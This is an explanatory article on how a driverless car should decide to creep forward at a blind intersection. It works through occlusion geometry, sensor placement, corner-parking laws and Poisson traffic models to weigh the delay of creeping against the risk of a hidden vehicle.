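# When a driverless car should creep forward at a blind intersection

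## What is hard about a blind intersection?

At a blind intersection, a building, hedge, line of parked cars or other roadside obstacle hides cross traffic from a driver who has to give way to it. Drivers usually edge forward until they can see. A driverless car has the same problem with its cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). "Cameras and other sensors require line of sight," the MIT roboticist Daniela Rus explained in MIT News' *Better autonomous "reasoning" at tricky intersections*. According to *Probabilistic Risk Metrics for Navigating Occluded Intersections* (McGill, Rosman and colleagues, 2019), 23% of fatal and 32% of non-fatal US crashes in 2016 happened at intersections, though that count does not separate out the blind ones.

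A driverless car is waiting at a stop sign on a side street in an American town. It needs to go straight across a busier street that has one lane each way, a 30 mph limit (about 13.4 metres per second) and no stop signs. Cars are parked along the kerb on both sides of the corner. The waiting car's nose is 3 metres short of the through lanes, where its sensors cover only about 15 metres of the cross street in either direction.

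Researchers call the car making the decision the ego car. It stands at an unsignalised intersection, where signs or priority rules decide who goes first instead of traffic lights. The parked cars block its view, which is called an occlusion. Occlusions can come and go, and Narksri and colleagues (2021) mention parked vehicles and trees that shed their leaves as examples in *Deadlock-Free Planner for Occluded Intersections Using Estimated Visibility of Hidden Vehicles*. The conflict zone is the area of road that the ego car and the cross traffic would both occupy, and the ego car has to enter and leave it before anyone else arrives.

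### Gaps that a driver can see

Without the parked cars, the driver at the stop line could watch cross traffic and look for a gap, the time between one vehicle and the next. If vehicles pass at 0, 4, 9 and 17 seconds, the gaps are four, five and eight seconds. An observer can conclude that a driver who lets the first two go and crosses in the third has a threshold between five and eight seconds.

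Traffic engineers call that threshold the critical gap, or critical headway. *Unsignalized Intersections*, an online summary of the method in the US Highway Capacity Manual (seventh edition, 2022), defines it as the shortest interval in the main traffic stream that lets one vehicle enter from the side street. On this definition, a driver accepts every gap at least that long and refuses every shorter one. McGill and colleagues describe it more loosely, as the gap at which going and not going are equally likely. The looser version fits real drivers better, because thresholds differ between drivers and can change over time for the same driver.

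PTV Group's *Two-way stop nodes*, the documentation for a traffic-planning program, lists the manual's base values for drivers coming out of a side street. The *Online Driver's Manual* from PennDOT, Pennsylvania's transport department, gives learners somewhat different numbers.

| Manoeuvre from the side street | Capacity manual, cross street with fewer than 4 lanes | Capacity manual, 4 lanes or more | Taught to Pennsylvania learners |
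|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | 6.2 s | 6.9 s | 8 s |
| Straight across | 6.5 s | 6.5 s | 6 s (30 mph street) |
| Left turn | 7.1 s | 7.5 s | 9 s |

Engineers adjust the base values to the site. Each percent of uphill slope adds 0.2 seconds to a left turn or a straight crossing, and a left turn at a T-shaped intersection needs 0.7 seconds less. A left turn out of a side street that climbs at 3% therefore needs 7.7 seconds at a crossroads and 7.0 seconds at a T-shaped intersection.

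The two sets of numbers have different purposes, and neither is a safety limit for a driverless car. The capacity manual is used to predict how many vehicles can get out of a side street, so its values describe the gaps drivers accept, including drivers who make someone behind them slow down. A driving manual is meant to keep beginners safe, which probably explains why it gives them so much more time for turns.

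A driverless car can work out how long it needs to clear the intersection. In the scheme that Narksri and colleagues use, the car must travel the distance to the conflict zone, plus the width of the cross street, plus its own length. If the conflict zone is 3 metres away, the cross street is 7 metres wide and the car is 5 metres long, the total is 15 metres. From a standstill, at a moderate acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, this takes about 3.9 seconds. The planner, the software that chooses the car's motion, compares this time with the time the nearest approaching vehicle needs to reach the conflict zone. The car goes if it can clear the zone first and otherwise waits outside it.

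The required gap, T, is this clearing time plus the safety margin the designers add. A margin of 2.6 seconds would bring the ego car's T to the human figure of 6.5 seconds. At 30 mph a vehicle covers about 87 metres in that time, so the ego car would need to see about 87 metres in both directions at once, but in the scene it can see only 15.

### An empty view and an empty road

With the parked cars back, the planner still uses the shortest arrival time among the vehicles that the sensors have detected. If they have detected none, there is no arrival time to compare, and the natural way to program that case is to treat the road as free. But the list of detected vehicles can be empty either because the street is deserted or because a parked van is hiding a car coming at 30 mph.

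The ego car's nose enters the conflict zone about 1.7 seconds after it sets off, and its tail leaves at 3.9 seconds. A car travelling at constant speed on the cross street will arrive between those times if it was roughly 23 to 52 metres away when the ego car set off. None of that stretch is visible from the stop line.

Suppose the hidden car is at first 40 metres away. By the time the ego car's nose reaches the through lane, the hidden car is 17 metres away, but its driver needs about 26 metres to stop, assuming a one-second reaction time and hard braking on a dry road. Narksri and colleagues describe the same outcome, in which the other vehicle comes into view too late for the ego car to brake or dodge. They also wrote in 2021 that most automated driving systems planned their motion using only the objects they had detected.

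McGill and colleagues accept that gap rules perform well where nothing blocks the view and the sensors miss nothing. But these rules cannot represent a piece of road that nobody has looked at. People also make mistakes by not looking in time. Poor observation at junctions (intersections) ranks first in *Top 10 reasons for failing the driving test in Great Britain*, which DVSA, the government's driving-test agency, compiled for April 2024 to March 2025. One of its examples is a candidate who looks only when the car is already partly in the next road.

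An obvious fix is to plan for the worst case. The planner assumes that an imagined vehicle, called a phantom, is just beyond the edge of the view and heading for the intersection at a constant high speed. The driverless car may go only if it could clear the conflict zone before the phantom arrives.

The rule prevents the blind dash, but in this scene it also keeps the ego car from ever going. A phantom vehicle 15 metres away at 30 mph arrives in 1.1 seconds, and the ego car needs 3.9 seconds even without a margin. Waiting doesn't help, because a minute later the edge of the view is still 15 metres away and a new vehicle could be just beyond it. The ego car would have to see 52 metres to go with no margin at all. It can't see further without moving, and under the rule it can't enter the intersection until it sees further. Narksri and colleagues call this a deadlock and expect it especially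 where the view is very short.

### Edging forward in law and in driver training

Human drivers escape the deadlock by creeping, which means moving slowly past the stop line to see more before they decide to cross. In some places the law requires it. *Stop signs and yield signs*, section 3323 of Pennsylvania's vehicle code, requires a driver to stop first at the marked line. If the view from there is not clear, the driver must give way to any pedestrian in the crosswalk and then "slowly pull forward from the stopped position" to a point with a clear view. The driver must still yield to any vehicle close enough to be a hazard. The section sets no speed for pulling forward and no limit on how far the car's nose may go.

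Other codes are less explicit. The stop-sign law printed in the Rhode Island DMV's *Stopping and Parking* specifies where a driver must stop but not what to do if the view from there is poor.

Britain's Highway Code also doesn't mention edging forward in its rules on emerging from a side road. Under the chapter *Using the road (159 to 203)*, drivers "MUST stop behind the line" at a junction with a stop sign (rule 171) and should not cross or join a road "until there is a gap large enough" (rule 170). Rule 194 mentions edging forward, but as a way of harassing pedestrians on a crossing. Parked cars cause the blocked view, and under *Highway Code Rule 243* (2024), drivers should not park within 10 metres of a junction except in an authorised space. In the American scene, parked cars that began 10 metres from the ego car's path would still leave a very short view.

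*Observation*, a text for people preparing for the British driving theory test, says parked cars can restrict the view so much that a driver must "stop and creep forward for a proper view". It adds that the last few metres are often crucial, and that the driver must get into a position to see without moving into the path of passing traffic.

At a tight corner those two instructions can conflict. A driver's eyes and a sensor in the middle of the roof are both a couple of metres behind the front bumper, so the car's nose may have to enter the lane before either has a proper view along it.

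The training text also gives a rule of thumb that if you can't see another vehicle, its driver usually can't see you. This is slightly inaccurate for a driverless car with a roof sensor, because the car's nose comes out first and a driver on the cross street can see it before the sensor can detect that driver's vehicle. The driver may still not slow down.

### Waiting, going blind and creeping

The ego car can wait at the line, cross without a clear view, or creep forward. Waiting delays its passengers and everyone queuing behind. It sometimes helps, when the obstruction is a bus at a stop or a van that will soon drive off. If a row of parked cars blocks the view, waiting may achieve nothing until their owners move them.

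Waiting also carries a mild safety risk. Under DVSA's *Guide to assessment and marking*, written for driving examiners, stopping and waiting when it is "safe and reasonable to proceed" is a serious fault, and one serious fault fails the candidate. According to the guide, hesitation is unlikely to be dangerous in itself unless it encourages other road users to put themselves at risk. An impatient driver swinging round a stationary driverless car would be an example. At a blind intersection, however, the waiting driver can't tell whether it is safe to proceed.

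On a quiet street, the stretch between 23 and 52 metres will usually be empty, and the ego car will cross blind without incident. This makes the choice easy to misjudge from experience, since even a bad policy can be expected to produce a long run of uneventful crossings there. The rare failure is a side-on collision. Driving examiners treat emerging into another vehicle's path without effective observation as a serious fault, or a dangerous one if actual danger results. Crossing quickly shortens the time in the conflict zone, but the planner still has no information about whether another vehicle is about to enter it.

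Creeping also takes time, though usually less than a long wait. The risk it adds depends on where the car's nose ends up. In the scene, the first two metres or so add little risk because the ego car is still within the width of the parking lane, where the only likely traffic is a cyclist or pedestrian. Past that, the nose is in the path of through traffic.

Once the car's nose is in the conflict zone, stopping no longer keeps it safe, as it did at the line. In the scheme of Narksri and colleagues, a car must stay out of the conflict zone unless it is sure of clearing it, and a car already partly inside can't do that. McGill and colleagues assume that the car cannot reverse along its path, which is realistic with a queue behind. They also found, according to MIT News, that lingering in the middle of the intersection raises the risk of a collision, so the low speed that makes creeping safe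 behind the parked cars becomes a hazard beyond them.

Narksri and colleagues are wary of the simplest way to break a deadlock, which is to have the ego car roll forward a fixed distance whenever it has stopped at the edge of the intersection. People on the cross street may not expect a car to appear there. A fixed distance also ignores the differences between corners. At one intersection the car may be able to see down the cross street while its front is still level with the parked cars, and at another it may not be able to until its bumper is well into the lane.

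## How much more does a car see as it creeps forward?

For a simple corner, you can use similar triangles to work out how much more the car sees. Seen from above, a line of sight runs from the car's sensor past the corner of a wall to a point on the cross street. The sensor can see the street only up to that point.

Let s be the distance from the sensor forward to the corner, a the sideways distance from the ego car's path to the corner, and b the distance from the corner on to the line that cross traffic drives along. The line of sight moves sideways by a while it goes forward by s. After s + b it has moved sideways by a(s + b)/s, and that is the visible distance:

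V = a(1 + b/s)

In *Deadlock-Free Planner for Occluded Intersections Using Estimated Visibility of Hidden Vehicles*, Narksri and colleagues use the same formula for a crossing between buildings, where a is half the width of the ego car's road and b is half the width of the cross street. Near the corner, the view grows as 1/s. This is more abrupt than the exponential growth they describe, because V has no upper limit as the sensor draws level with the corner. If a and b are both 2.5 metres, a sensor 10 metres short of the corner covers 3.1 metres of the cross street. At 1 metre it covers 8.8 metres, and at 10 centimetres it covers 65 metres.

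Under the phantom-vehicle rule, V has to be at least vT, the distance that a vehicle at speed v covers during the required gap T. Solving for s gives the distance from the corner within which the sensor sees enough:

s* = ab/(vT − a)

If vT is no larger than a, the view is long enough from any distance and the car needn't creep at all.

### A narrow crossing and a wide one

Suppose two roads of equal width cross at right angles, with walls at the road's edge. The ego car and the cross traffic both drive down the middle, so a and b are each half the road's width. The ego car is 4.5 metres long, has its sensor 2 metres behind the front bumper and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. Cross traffic travels at 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second), and there is no safety margin.

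On roads 5 metres wide, a driverless car with its nose at the edge of the cross street sees 5.6 metres along it. A hidden vehicle covers that distance in 0.7 seconds. The driverless car needs 3.1 seconds from a standstill to travel 9.5 metres, the width of the street plus its own length. The next table shows how the view changes as the nose moves out from the edge.

| Nose past the edge | Visible distance | Time for a hidden vehicle to arrive | Time the ego car needs |
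|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 5.6 m | 0.7 s | 3.1 s |
| 0.5 m | 6.7 m | 0.8 s | 3.0 s |
| 1.0 m | 8.8 m | 1.1 s | 2.9 s |
| 1.5 m | 15.0 m | 1.8 s | 2.8 s |
| 1.7 m | 23.3 m | 2.8 s | 2.8 s |
| 1.8 m | 33.8 m | 4.1 s | 2.8 s |

The first metre of creeping adds about 3 metres of view, and the next 70 centimetres add nearly 15. The time the driverless car needs barely changes, because creeping shortens its remaining trip only a little. The time the view allows equals the time the car needs when its nose is 1.7 metres past the edge and its sensor is 0.3 metres short of the corner.

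A car 1.7 metres wide driving down the middle of a 5 metre road is 1.65 metres from each edge. The driverless car gets the view it needs just as its bumper reaches the side of the passing car.

Roads 15 metres wide are much easier. With its nose at the edge, the ego car sees 35.6 metres, which a hidden vehicle covers in 4.3 seconds. The ego car needs 4.4 seconds to clear the street, so it has to creep only about 0.1 metres. A car on the centre line would then pass more than 6 metres from its nose. Tripling the width multiplies the product ab by nine but raises the clearing time by less than half.

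This example uses the same car length and cross-traffic speed as the simulations in *Occlusion-aware speed and road position planning for autonomous vehicles* (Narksri, 2022), a Nagoya University doctoral thesis that extends the earlier paper. The simulated car accelerated harder, at 3 metres per second squared. At that rate the ego car would clear the 15 metre road in 3.6 seconds and wouldn't need to creep. Consistent with this, the simulated car slowed down on the approach and then crossed without stopping.

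### Faster traffic, a safety margin and the near lane

Cross-traffic speed matters less than one might expect at the narrow crossing and more at the wide one. The table shows how far past the edge the car creeps when one factor changes and the rest stay as before. The 2.6-second margin is the one that raised the car's figure at the American stop sign to the human figure of 6.5 seconds.

| What changes | 5 m roads | 15 m roads |
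|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.70 m | 0.08 m |
| Cross traffic at 50 km/h | 1.83 m | 0.93 m |
| Safety margin of 2.6 s | 1.85 m | 0.88 m |
| Cross traffic in the middle of the near half of the road | 1.85 m | 1.01 m |
| Ego car accelerates at 3 m/s² | 1.62 m | none |

On the narrow roads, the nose has to go between 1.6 and 1.9 metres past the edge in every case. The view widens so quickly there that seeing much farther takes only a few more centimetres. The nose never has to go more than 2 metres past the edge, however fast the cross traffic is, because at that point the sensor is level with the corner and has a clear view straight along the street.

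Whether creeping is safe depends on how much clear space lies between the corner and the side of a passing car. On the wide roads it is several metres, so even the longer creeps in the table are harmless. On the narrow roads it is 1.65 metres if traffic keeps to the middle. If a vehicle keeps to the near half of the road, its side is only about 0.4 metres from the edge. It is also harder to see, so the ego car would have to put its nose well into that vehicle's path before it could see far enough.

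The formula treats the ego car as a thin line, although the car's side is 0.85 metres nearer to the approaching vehicle than its centre. Allowing for this adds only 1 centimetre of creeping on the narrow roads and 5 centimetres on the wide ones. Errors in the assumed speed or in the car's position on the road would probably matter more.

### Where the sensor sits

Each centimetre between the front bumper and the sensor adds roughly a centimetre of creeping. With a sensor in the bumper, the ego car would not need to creep in either example. It would see enough with its nose still 0.3 metres short of the edge on the 5 metre roads and 1.8 metres short on the 15 metre roads.

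Narksri and colleagues compared two sensor positions in simulation, one at the front of the car and one 2 metres back, where a roof lidar would be. On 5 metre roads, the car with the roof sensor stopped and waited before crossing. With the front sensor, it slowed to 1.82 metres per second, roughly a brisk walking pace, and crossed without stopping. On 15 metre roads, the car didn't stop with either sensor. Its lowest speed was 3.32 metres per second with the roof sensor and 4.82 with the front one.

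Those speeds depend on more than geometry, because the simulated planner also allowed for hidden drivers slowing down once they could see the ego car, and the test assumed perfect perception. But the result is in the direction the formula predicts, and the difference is larger on narrower roads.

Cars usually carry their main sensors near the middle because they need to see all round, as Narksri and colleagues point out. Adding a sensor at each front corner is an obvious compromise. Sensor height makes no difference when a wall blocks the view, but at corners lined with parked cars, a sensor at bumper height can't see over them, while one on the roof may see over a low saloon to the top of a car beyond it.

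### Moving sideways in the lane

The visible distance is proportional to a, so a car can also see farther by staying farther from the corner that blocks its view. It has to do this on the approach, because it can't move sideways once it has stopped at the line.

At a crossing with walls on both sides, a car that shifts sideways sees farther in one direction but less far in the other. On the 5 metre roads, with the car's nose at the edge, a shift of 1 metre to the left lengthens the view to the right from 5.6 to 7.9 metres and shortens the view to the left to 3.4 metres. The car has to be sure of both directions, so it would need to creep 1.83 metres instead of 1.70. The shift helps where only one side is blocked, or where one corner is much tighter than the other.

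Narksri used CARLA, a driving simulator, to measure the share of the relevant lanes that the sensor could see. At an intersection with a building on the right, the sensor saw slightly more from 2 metres left of the lane's centre than from the centre, and it saw least from 2 metres right of the centre. With kiosks and a bin added at the corner, the gain from keeping left was clearest over the last two metres or so before the intersection.

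A shift of 2 metres could take a car out of its lane, so Narksri then built a planner that could shift the car only about 1 metre either way. It scored several parallel paths on visibility, collision risk, distance from the lane's centre and smoothness. The simulated car drove straight through a T-junction, past a side road on its right where another vehicle stood out of sight. Narksri ran the planner 50 times for each of three positions of the hidden vehicle, with the corner both open and cluttered, and compared it with a planner that ignored visibility.

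The new planner found the hidden vehicle earlier on average in five of the six set-ups, but in four of those five the improvement was less than a metre of travel. In the sixth, it found the vehicle 0.2 metres later. The one large gain, 3.6 metres, came from a chance feature of the street layout. Keeping left gave the lidar a wider gap between a building and a lamp post, and in some runs it detected the hidden vehicle through that gap.

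A shift helped far more when the car was behind a parked truck that hid a second truck parked 15 metres further on. The planner that moved over found the second truck in 39 of 50 runs, compared with 6 for the planner that kept to the centre. This fits the formula, even though the scene isn't an intersection. A car directly behind a truck has a very small a, so one more metre is a large proportional change. A few of the centre-keeping planner's successes were luck, since false detections sometimes made the car swerve left.

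Narksri warns that keeping to the edge of the lane also brings the car closer to traffic in the next lane, whose drivers may misread the car's movement and react unsafely.

Streets with parked cars on both sides are a problem for planners that score each hidden area separately. Moving away from the cars on one side worsens the view on the other, so such a planner may stay in the middle or move in odd ways. Gilhuly, Sadeghi and Smith (2024), in *Estimating Visibility from Alternate Perspectives for Motion Planning with Occlusions*, instead gave each position in the lane a single score, the expected share of all the relevant hidden area that a sensor would see from there. Hidden areas count only if a pedestrian or vehicle there could reach the driverless car's path in time. They report that their planner behaved better than earlier visibility planners in simulated streets with hidden areas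 on both sides.

### Walls, parked cars and buses

Buildings don't move, so a driverless car can store them in a map and work out the view before it arrives. Narksri did this for a residential area and a hill near Nagoya University. The flat formula doesn't account for the hill's crest, which hides the road on the other side, but a stored map can. Narksri's method works in three dimensions and counts a stretch of lane as visible if the sensor has a clear line to a point 1.5 metres above it, about the height of a car.

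Gilhuly and colleagues assume a stored map that accurately shows buildings and lamp posts but not parked cars, so the live sensors have to detect those. Narksri's first method also left out parked cars, and the later planner accounted for them by adding the current lidar scan. A car relying on the map alone could approach a corner expecting a good view and find a parked van blocking it.

Parked cars also stand further out than walls do. At the American stop sign, the ego car waits with its nose 3 metres short of the through lanes and can see 15 metres each way. If its sensor is 2 metres behind the bumper, that view is consistent with parked cars whose outer sides are half a metre short of the lanes, starting 10 metres to the left of the ego car's path and about 6.6 metres to the right. Traffic from the left is in the near lane, so it determines how far the ego car must creep. The car has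 to creep 3.85 metres to see far enough, which puts its nose 0.85 metres into the lane. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, that is level with the side of a passing car.

If a bus replaces the parked cars on the left, with its side level with the edge of the lane, it sticks out only half a metre further than they did. The view from the stop line drops only from 15 metres to 13.5, but the car now has to creep 4.5 metres, which puts its nose almost 1.5 metres into the lane. When a blocker reaches right out to the line of traffic, b is close to zero and V stays close to a, so creeping reveals almost nothing until the sensor is level with the corner.

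A bus that blocks the view will move off, but moving vehicles can also block a view that was clear, for instance when a van pulls up just as the ego car has started to edge out. The planner therefore has to keep recalculating V as the car creeps forward.

Neither of the two visibility planners predicts how a blocker will move. Gilhuly and colleagues assume nothing in the scene moves, and leave moving objects to later work. Narksri's planner allows for change only roughly. It checks ten positions along each possible path and, because obstacles may have moved by the time the car gets there, gives each position 85% of the weight of the one before, so the tenth counts for less than a quarter as much as the first.

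### Keeping parked cars away from corners

Cities can lengthen a car's view by banning parking near the corner, which American planners call daylighting. California's *Assembly Bill No. 413* (2023) bans stopping or parking within 20 feet (6.1 metres) of the approach side of any crosswalk, marked or unmarked, or within 15 feet where the pavement has been built out into the road. The City of San Diego describes 20 feet as about one and a half car lengths.

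The law is meant to protect pedestrians, and it clears only part of the view that a car on the side street needs. On a two-way street, according to the City of Malibu, it covers only the right-hand side as a driver approaches the crosswalk. For the car at the stop sign, that is the kerb to its left, where parked cars hide the near lane. Cars parked to its right may stay, because drivers in the lane beside them pass them only after crossing the intersection.

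Suppose drivers had been parking right up to the crosswalk on the left, and the ban moves them back 6.1 metres. The creeping distance needed to see left falls from 3.85 metres to about 3.3. But the view to the right hasn't changed, so the car still has to creep 3.5 metres to see far enough on that side. Its nose now stops half a metre into the lane, about 35 centimetres short of a passing car's side. This is an improvement, though the passing driver might still be uncomfortable.

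A city may set a different distance for the ban if it finds that established safety standards justify it, and it may allow commercial loading inside the 20 feet. In a commentary, Streetsblog California (2023) objected that delivery trucks tend to block more of the view than cars do. Another part of the same section lets cities authorise buses to stop in unmarked crosswalks to pick up passengers. A driverless car therefore can't assume from the law alone that the first 20 feet are empty.

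A driverless car can't count on every driver obeying, either. Until January 2025, cities could only issue warnings unless paint or a sign marked the spot. In *Police across CA now writing citations for violators of new 'daylighting' parking*, Garcia (2026) reported in July that police across the state had started issuing $63 tickets. The California DMV told the driverless-car industry about the rule before it took effect, in *Changes to Vehicle Parking Prohibitions* (2023). The rule applies to driverless cars too, and a robotaxi that stops beside a crosswalk to let someone out blocks the corner for everyone else.

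It is disputed whether clearing corners, known as daylighting, reduces injuries. New York City's transport department, NYC DOT, concluded that daylighting works only when "applied appropriately". Its study compared the injury records of 756 daylighted zones and 7,558 intersections with other places in the city, according to amNewYork (2025). Most of the 7,558 intersections were places where a fire hydrant keeps the kerb clear, and those had injury rates 30% higher. The department found some benefit where physical objects kept vehicles out, but no significant benefit elsewhere.

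A City Council review challenged the study. Streetsblog NYC (2025) also cites a six-year Seattle study in which collisions between cars and pedestrians fell 12% when the city banned parking within 30 feet. The hydrant result is weak evidence about corners because a hydrant zone isn't the same as a daylighted zone. None of these figures measures how far a driver on the side street could see.

One possible reason for the New York result is that drivers go faster where the kerb is clear. If traffic past the stop sign sped up from 30 to 35 mph after the ban, the ego car would have to creep nearly 3.7 metres instead of 3.5, which would cancel about half of the ban's benefit.

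## When is creeping worth its delay?

The geometry of a corner determines how far forward the ego car must creep to see enough, but whether creeping is worth the delay also depends on the traffic. A blind dash almost always succeeds on a street with ten vehicles an hour, while a car that has crept out far enough to see everything may still wait half a minute on a street with 1,800.

Traffic engineers often start by modeling arrivals as a Poisson process, in which vehicles reach the intersection at an average rate of λ per second and the chance of an arrival in the next second doesn't depend on how long ago the last vehicle passed. The chance that no vehicle arrives for t seconds is e^(−λt). At 360 vehicles an hour, λ is 0.1, so the chance that no vehicle arrives for six seconds is 55%.

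The example is still the American stop sign with parked cars on both sides and traffic at 30 mph. λ includes vehicles from both directions. The required gap T is 6 seconds, because the ego car needs 3.9 seconds to clear the conflict zone and the rest is a margin of about two seconds.

### The wait for a gap the car can see

Suppose the ego car already has a clear view. It goes as soon as the next vehicle is at least T seconds away. Its mean wait is

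(e^(λT) − 1 − λT)/λ

The formula comes from counting the gaps that the car refuses. After each passing vehicle, the next gap is long enough with probability e^(−λT), so on average the car refuses e^(λT) − 1 gaps before it takes one. Multiplying that number by the average length of a refused gap gives the average wait. At 720 vehicles an hour, 30% of gaps reach six seconds. The car refuses 2.3 gaps on average, each about 2.4 seconds long, and waits 5.6 seconds.

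| Vehicles per hour, both directions | Chance of going at once | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 74% | 1.0 s |
| 360 | 55% | 2.2 s |
| 720 | 30% | 5.6 s |
| 1,080 | 17% | 10.8 s |
| 1,800 | 5% | 32 s |

In light traffic, the wait roughly doubles when the flow doubles. In heavier traffic it grows much faster, tripling when the flow rises from 1,080 to 1,800 vehicles.

W. F. Adams derived the formula in 1936 for pedestrians crossing a road, according to Cowan (1984) in *Adams' formula revised*. Traffic engineers still call it Adams' delay. In the US federal monograph chapter *Unsignalized Intersection Theory*, Troutbeck and Brilon describe it as the minimum average delay on a side street, because it leaves out time spent queueing.

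### The chance that a vehicle is hidden

With the parked cars back, the ego car at the stop line sees a distance V along the cross street. At speed v, a vehicle at the edge of that view is V/v seconds away. Any vehicle closer than that is in plain sight, and any vehicle more than T seconds away will arrive too late to matter. The dangerous ones are in between, and the chance that there is at least one is

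1 − e^(−λ(T − V/v))

| Vehicles per hour | 1 s of view | 3 s of view | 5 s of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 22% | 14% | 5% |
| 360 | 39% | 26% | 10% |
| 720 | 63% | 45% | 18% |
| 1,080 | 78% | 59% | 26% |
| 1,800 | 92% | 78% | 39% |

At the stop sign, the car's 15 metres of view equal 1.1 seconds, so the first column applies. If the car can see further in one direction than the other, the planner calculates λ(T − V/v) for each direction and adds the two. If 180 vehicles an hour come from each direction, and the car has three seconds of view to the left and one to the right, the chance is 33%.

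These percentages are the chances of a conflict, meaning that a vehicle would arrive before the required gap is over. Many of those vehicles would miss the ego car, which is in the conflict zone only from 1.7 to 3.9 seconds after it sets off. At 360 vehicles an hour, the chance of an arrival in that period is 20%, about half the 39% in the table. The other vehicles would pass just before the car enters the zone or within the margin after it leaves.

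### Watching from the stop line

If vehicles arrive at random and the obstruction is fixed, a minute of empty road does not make the next crossing safer. The vehicles now hidden behind the parked cars are not the ones that could have passed during that minute, and in a Poisson process the number of arrivals in one period is independent of the number in the next. At 360 vehicles an hour, the chance of a hidden conflict is 39% when the ego car arrives and still 39% a minute later.

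The risk model of McGill and colleagues divides each lane into short segments and gives each one a probability of containing a vehicle. When something blocks the view completely, that probability stays at the arrival rate. If the designer sets the rate at its maximum of one, the model treats every hidden segment as occupied until the sensors have seen it empty, as the phantom-vehicle rule does. The estimated risk falls as the car moves forward and more segments come into view. The car goes once the expected number of incidents, including near misses, is below 0.02. McGill and colleagues chose that threshold so that the car would not wait indefinitely, so it is not based on safety alone.

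To lower the chance, the ego car has to move or get information from somewhere else. It can also use what it saw of the street on the approach, but that information is soon out of date.

### Three minutes at a traffic light

Watching does help a car that doesn't know λ. The car can learn how busy the road is, though not where the next vehicle is, and a blind crossing might be acceptable if the road is quiet enough.

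Shetty, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity*, calculated how long that would take. In their scene, a driverless car at a junction with traffic lights is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. A queue of oncoming cars, also waiting to turn left, hides the through lane behind them, where traffic moves at 25 mph. A driver in the hidden lane first sees the turning car from 12 metres short of the conflict zone but needs 23.45 metres to react and stop. Any vehicle between those two distances, a stretch equal to about one second of traffic, is a conflict.

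Shetty and colleagues based the tolerable risk on the San Francisco junction with the most crashes of this type, Market Street and Octavia Street, which had ten between 2011 and 2017. Using an assumed number of left turns there, they estimated about one collision per 70,000 turns. They also assumed 1,490 conflicts for every collision, which makes the limit a 2.1% chance of a conflict per turn. A blind turn meets that limit only if fewer than about 75 vehicles an hour use the hidden lane.

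The car therefore watches the lane and turns only if it has seen no vehicle for 443 seconds. On a road with 75 or more vehicles an hour, the chance of seeing none for that long is at most one in 10,000. In an appendix, Shetty and colleagues allow for the car braking or accelerating to avoid a collision during the turn. This shortens the dangerous part of the turn by a factor of 2.6 and reduces the wait to about 170 seconds.

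The wait is 170 seconds only if no vehicle passes in that time. If one does, the car has to start the test again. On a street with only 36 vehicles an hour, the chance of seeing none for 170 seconds is 18%. The wait would halve if the acceptable chance of being wrong about the traffic were one in 100 instead of one in 10,000. A car with reliable traffic counts for the junction could skip most of the wait.

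The calculation also excludes creeping, because Shetty and colleagues reason that most traffic laws forbid a left-turning driver to enter a junction intending to stop there for a better view. Pennsylvania law, by contrast, requires a driver at a stop sign to pull forward for a better view. The 170 seconds is therefore the delay for a car that stays put at a different kind of junction, and is little guide to how long a creeping car would take.

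### The break-even rule

The ego car can cross blind now, or creep for Δt seconds and then decide. Creeping pays if

Δt < K × q × (the fall in the chance of a hidden conflict)

K is the number of seconds of delay the designers would accept to avoid one collision, and q is the chance that a conflict becomes a collision. This chance is below one because some vehicles miss anyway and some drivers brake or swerve in time.

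In traffic of 360 vehicles an hour, creeping from one second of view to a full view removes a 39% chance of a conflict. The table gives the longest creep that is worth making for that gain.

| | q = 1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| K = 200 | 79 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| K = 1,000,000 | 4.6 days | 66 minutes |

At this corner the ego car needs to creep 3.85 metres, which takes about four seconds. Creeping is easily worth its delay in three of the four cells. With K = 200 and q = 0.01 it isn't, and under the rule the car should drive out blind.

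The rewards in one well-known learning experiment imply K = 200, which is far too low for a real street. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth $18, a second is worth half a cent, so K = 200 puts the cost of a collision at one dollar. One million seconds are worth $5,000, which would cover repairs to a dented door but perhaps not treatment for a broken leg.

Crash records suggest how much delay an ordinary turn justifies. In slides, Shetty (2023) estimates the economic cost of crashes on the Pacific Coast Highway in Torrance, California, at $100.80 per 1,000 left turns and $4.20 per 1,000 right turns. If time is worth $18 an hour, the crash cost per left turn equals about 20 seconds of one person's time, and the crash cost per right turn equals less than one second. Adding a minute to every left turn there would therefore waste more in time than it saved in crash costs, even if it prevented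 every crash.

Shetty estimates the chance of a crash per left turn at 6.7 in a million at one Torrance junction and about a seventieth of that at another. At 360 vehicles an hour and q = 0.01, a blind crossing has a 0.4% chance of collision, nearly 600 times the higher of those estimates.

The right value of q is hard to estimate. Shetty and colleagues take their 1,490 conflicts per collision from William Glauz and colleagues' 1985 work on traffic conflicts, which also gives 2,040 for traffic crossing at right angles, a figure that would make q about 0.0005. But those ratios come from ordinary traffic, where most drivers can see each other early. A driver who meets a car coming out from behind a van has less time to react. Shetty and colleagues also say that their ratio is too high for a hidden lane, because their model has already counted the braking. They define a conflict more narrowly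 too, as a case where braking alone can't stop a vehicle in time. Even with q = 0.0005 and K at one million, the rule would allow more than three minutes of creeping at 360 vehicles an hour.

### Counting the whole delay

The delay Δt includes both the four seconds of creeping and the time the car then waits for a gap in the traffic it can now see. A car that crosses blind doesn't wait for a gap.

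Creeping recovers some of its delay because it shortens the crossing. After creeping 3.85 metres, the ego car has about 11 metres left to travel instead of 15. This takes 3.3 seconds instead of 3.9 from a standstill, or 2.9 if the car is still rolling at one metre per second. The shorter crossing also lowers T, so the car can use shorter gaps. In heavy traffic this saves more time than the faster crossing does. At 1,800 vehicles an hour, cutting T from 6 to 5.5 seconds cuts the mean wait from 32 seconds to 24.

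The next table combines these effects for a four-second creep that takes the car from one second of view to a full view. The last column gives the smallest K × q at which creeping is worth its delay.

| Vehicles per hour | Extra delay | Fall in the chance of a conflict | K × q must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 s | 1.4 points | 257 s |
| 180 | 4.3 s | 22 points | 19 s |
| 360 | 5.3 s | 39 points | 13 s |
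| 720 | 7.9 s | 63 points | 13 s |
| 1,080 | 11.9 s | 78 points | 15 s |
| 1,800 | 27 s | 92 points | 29 s |

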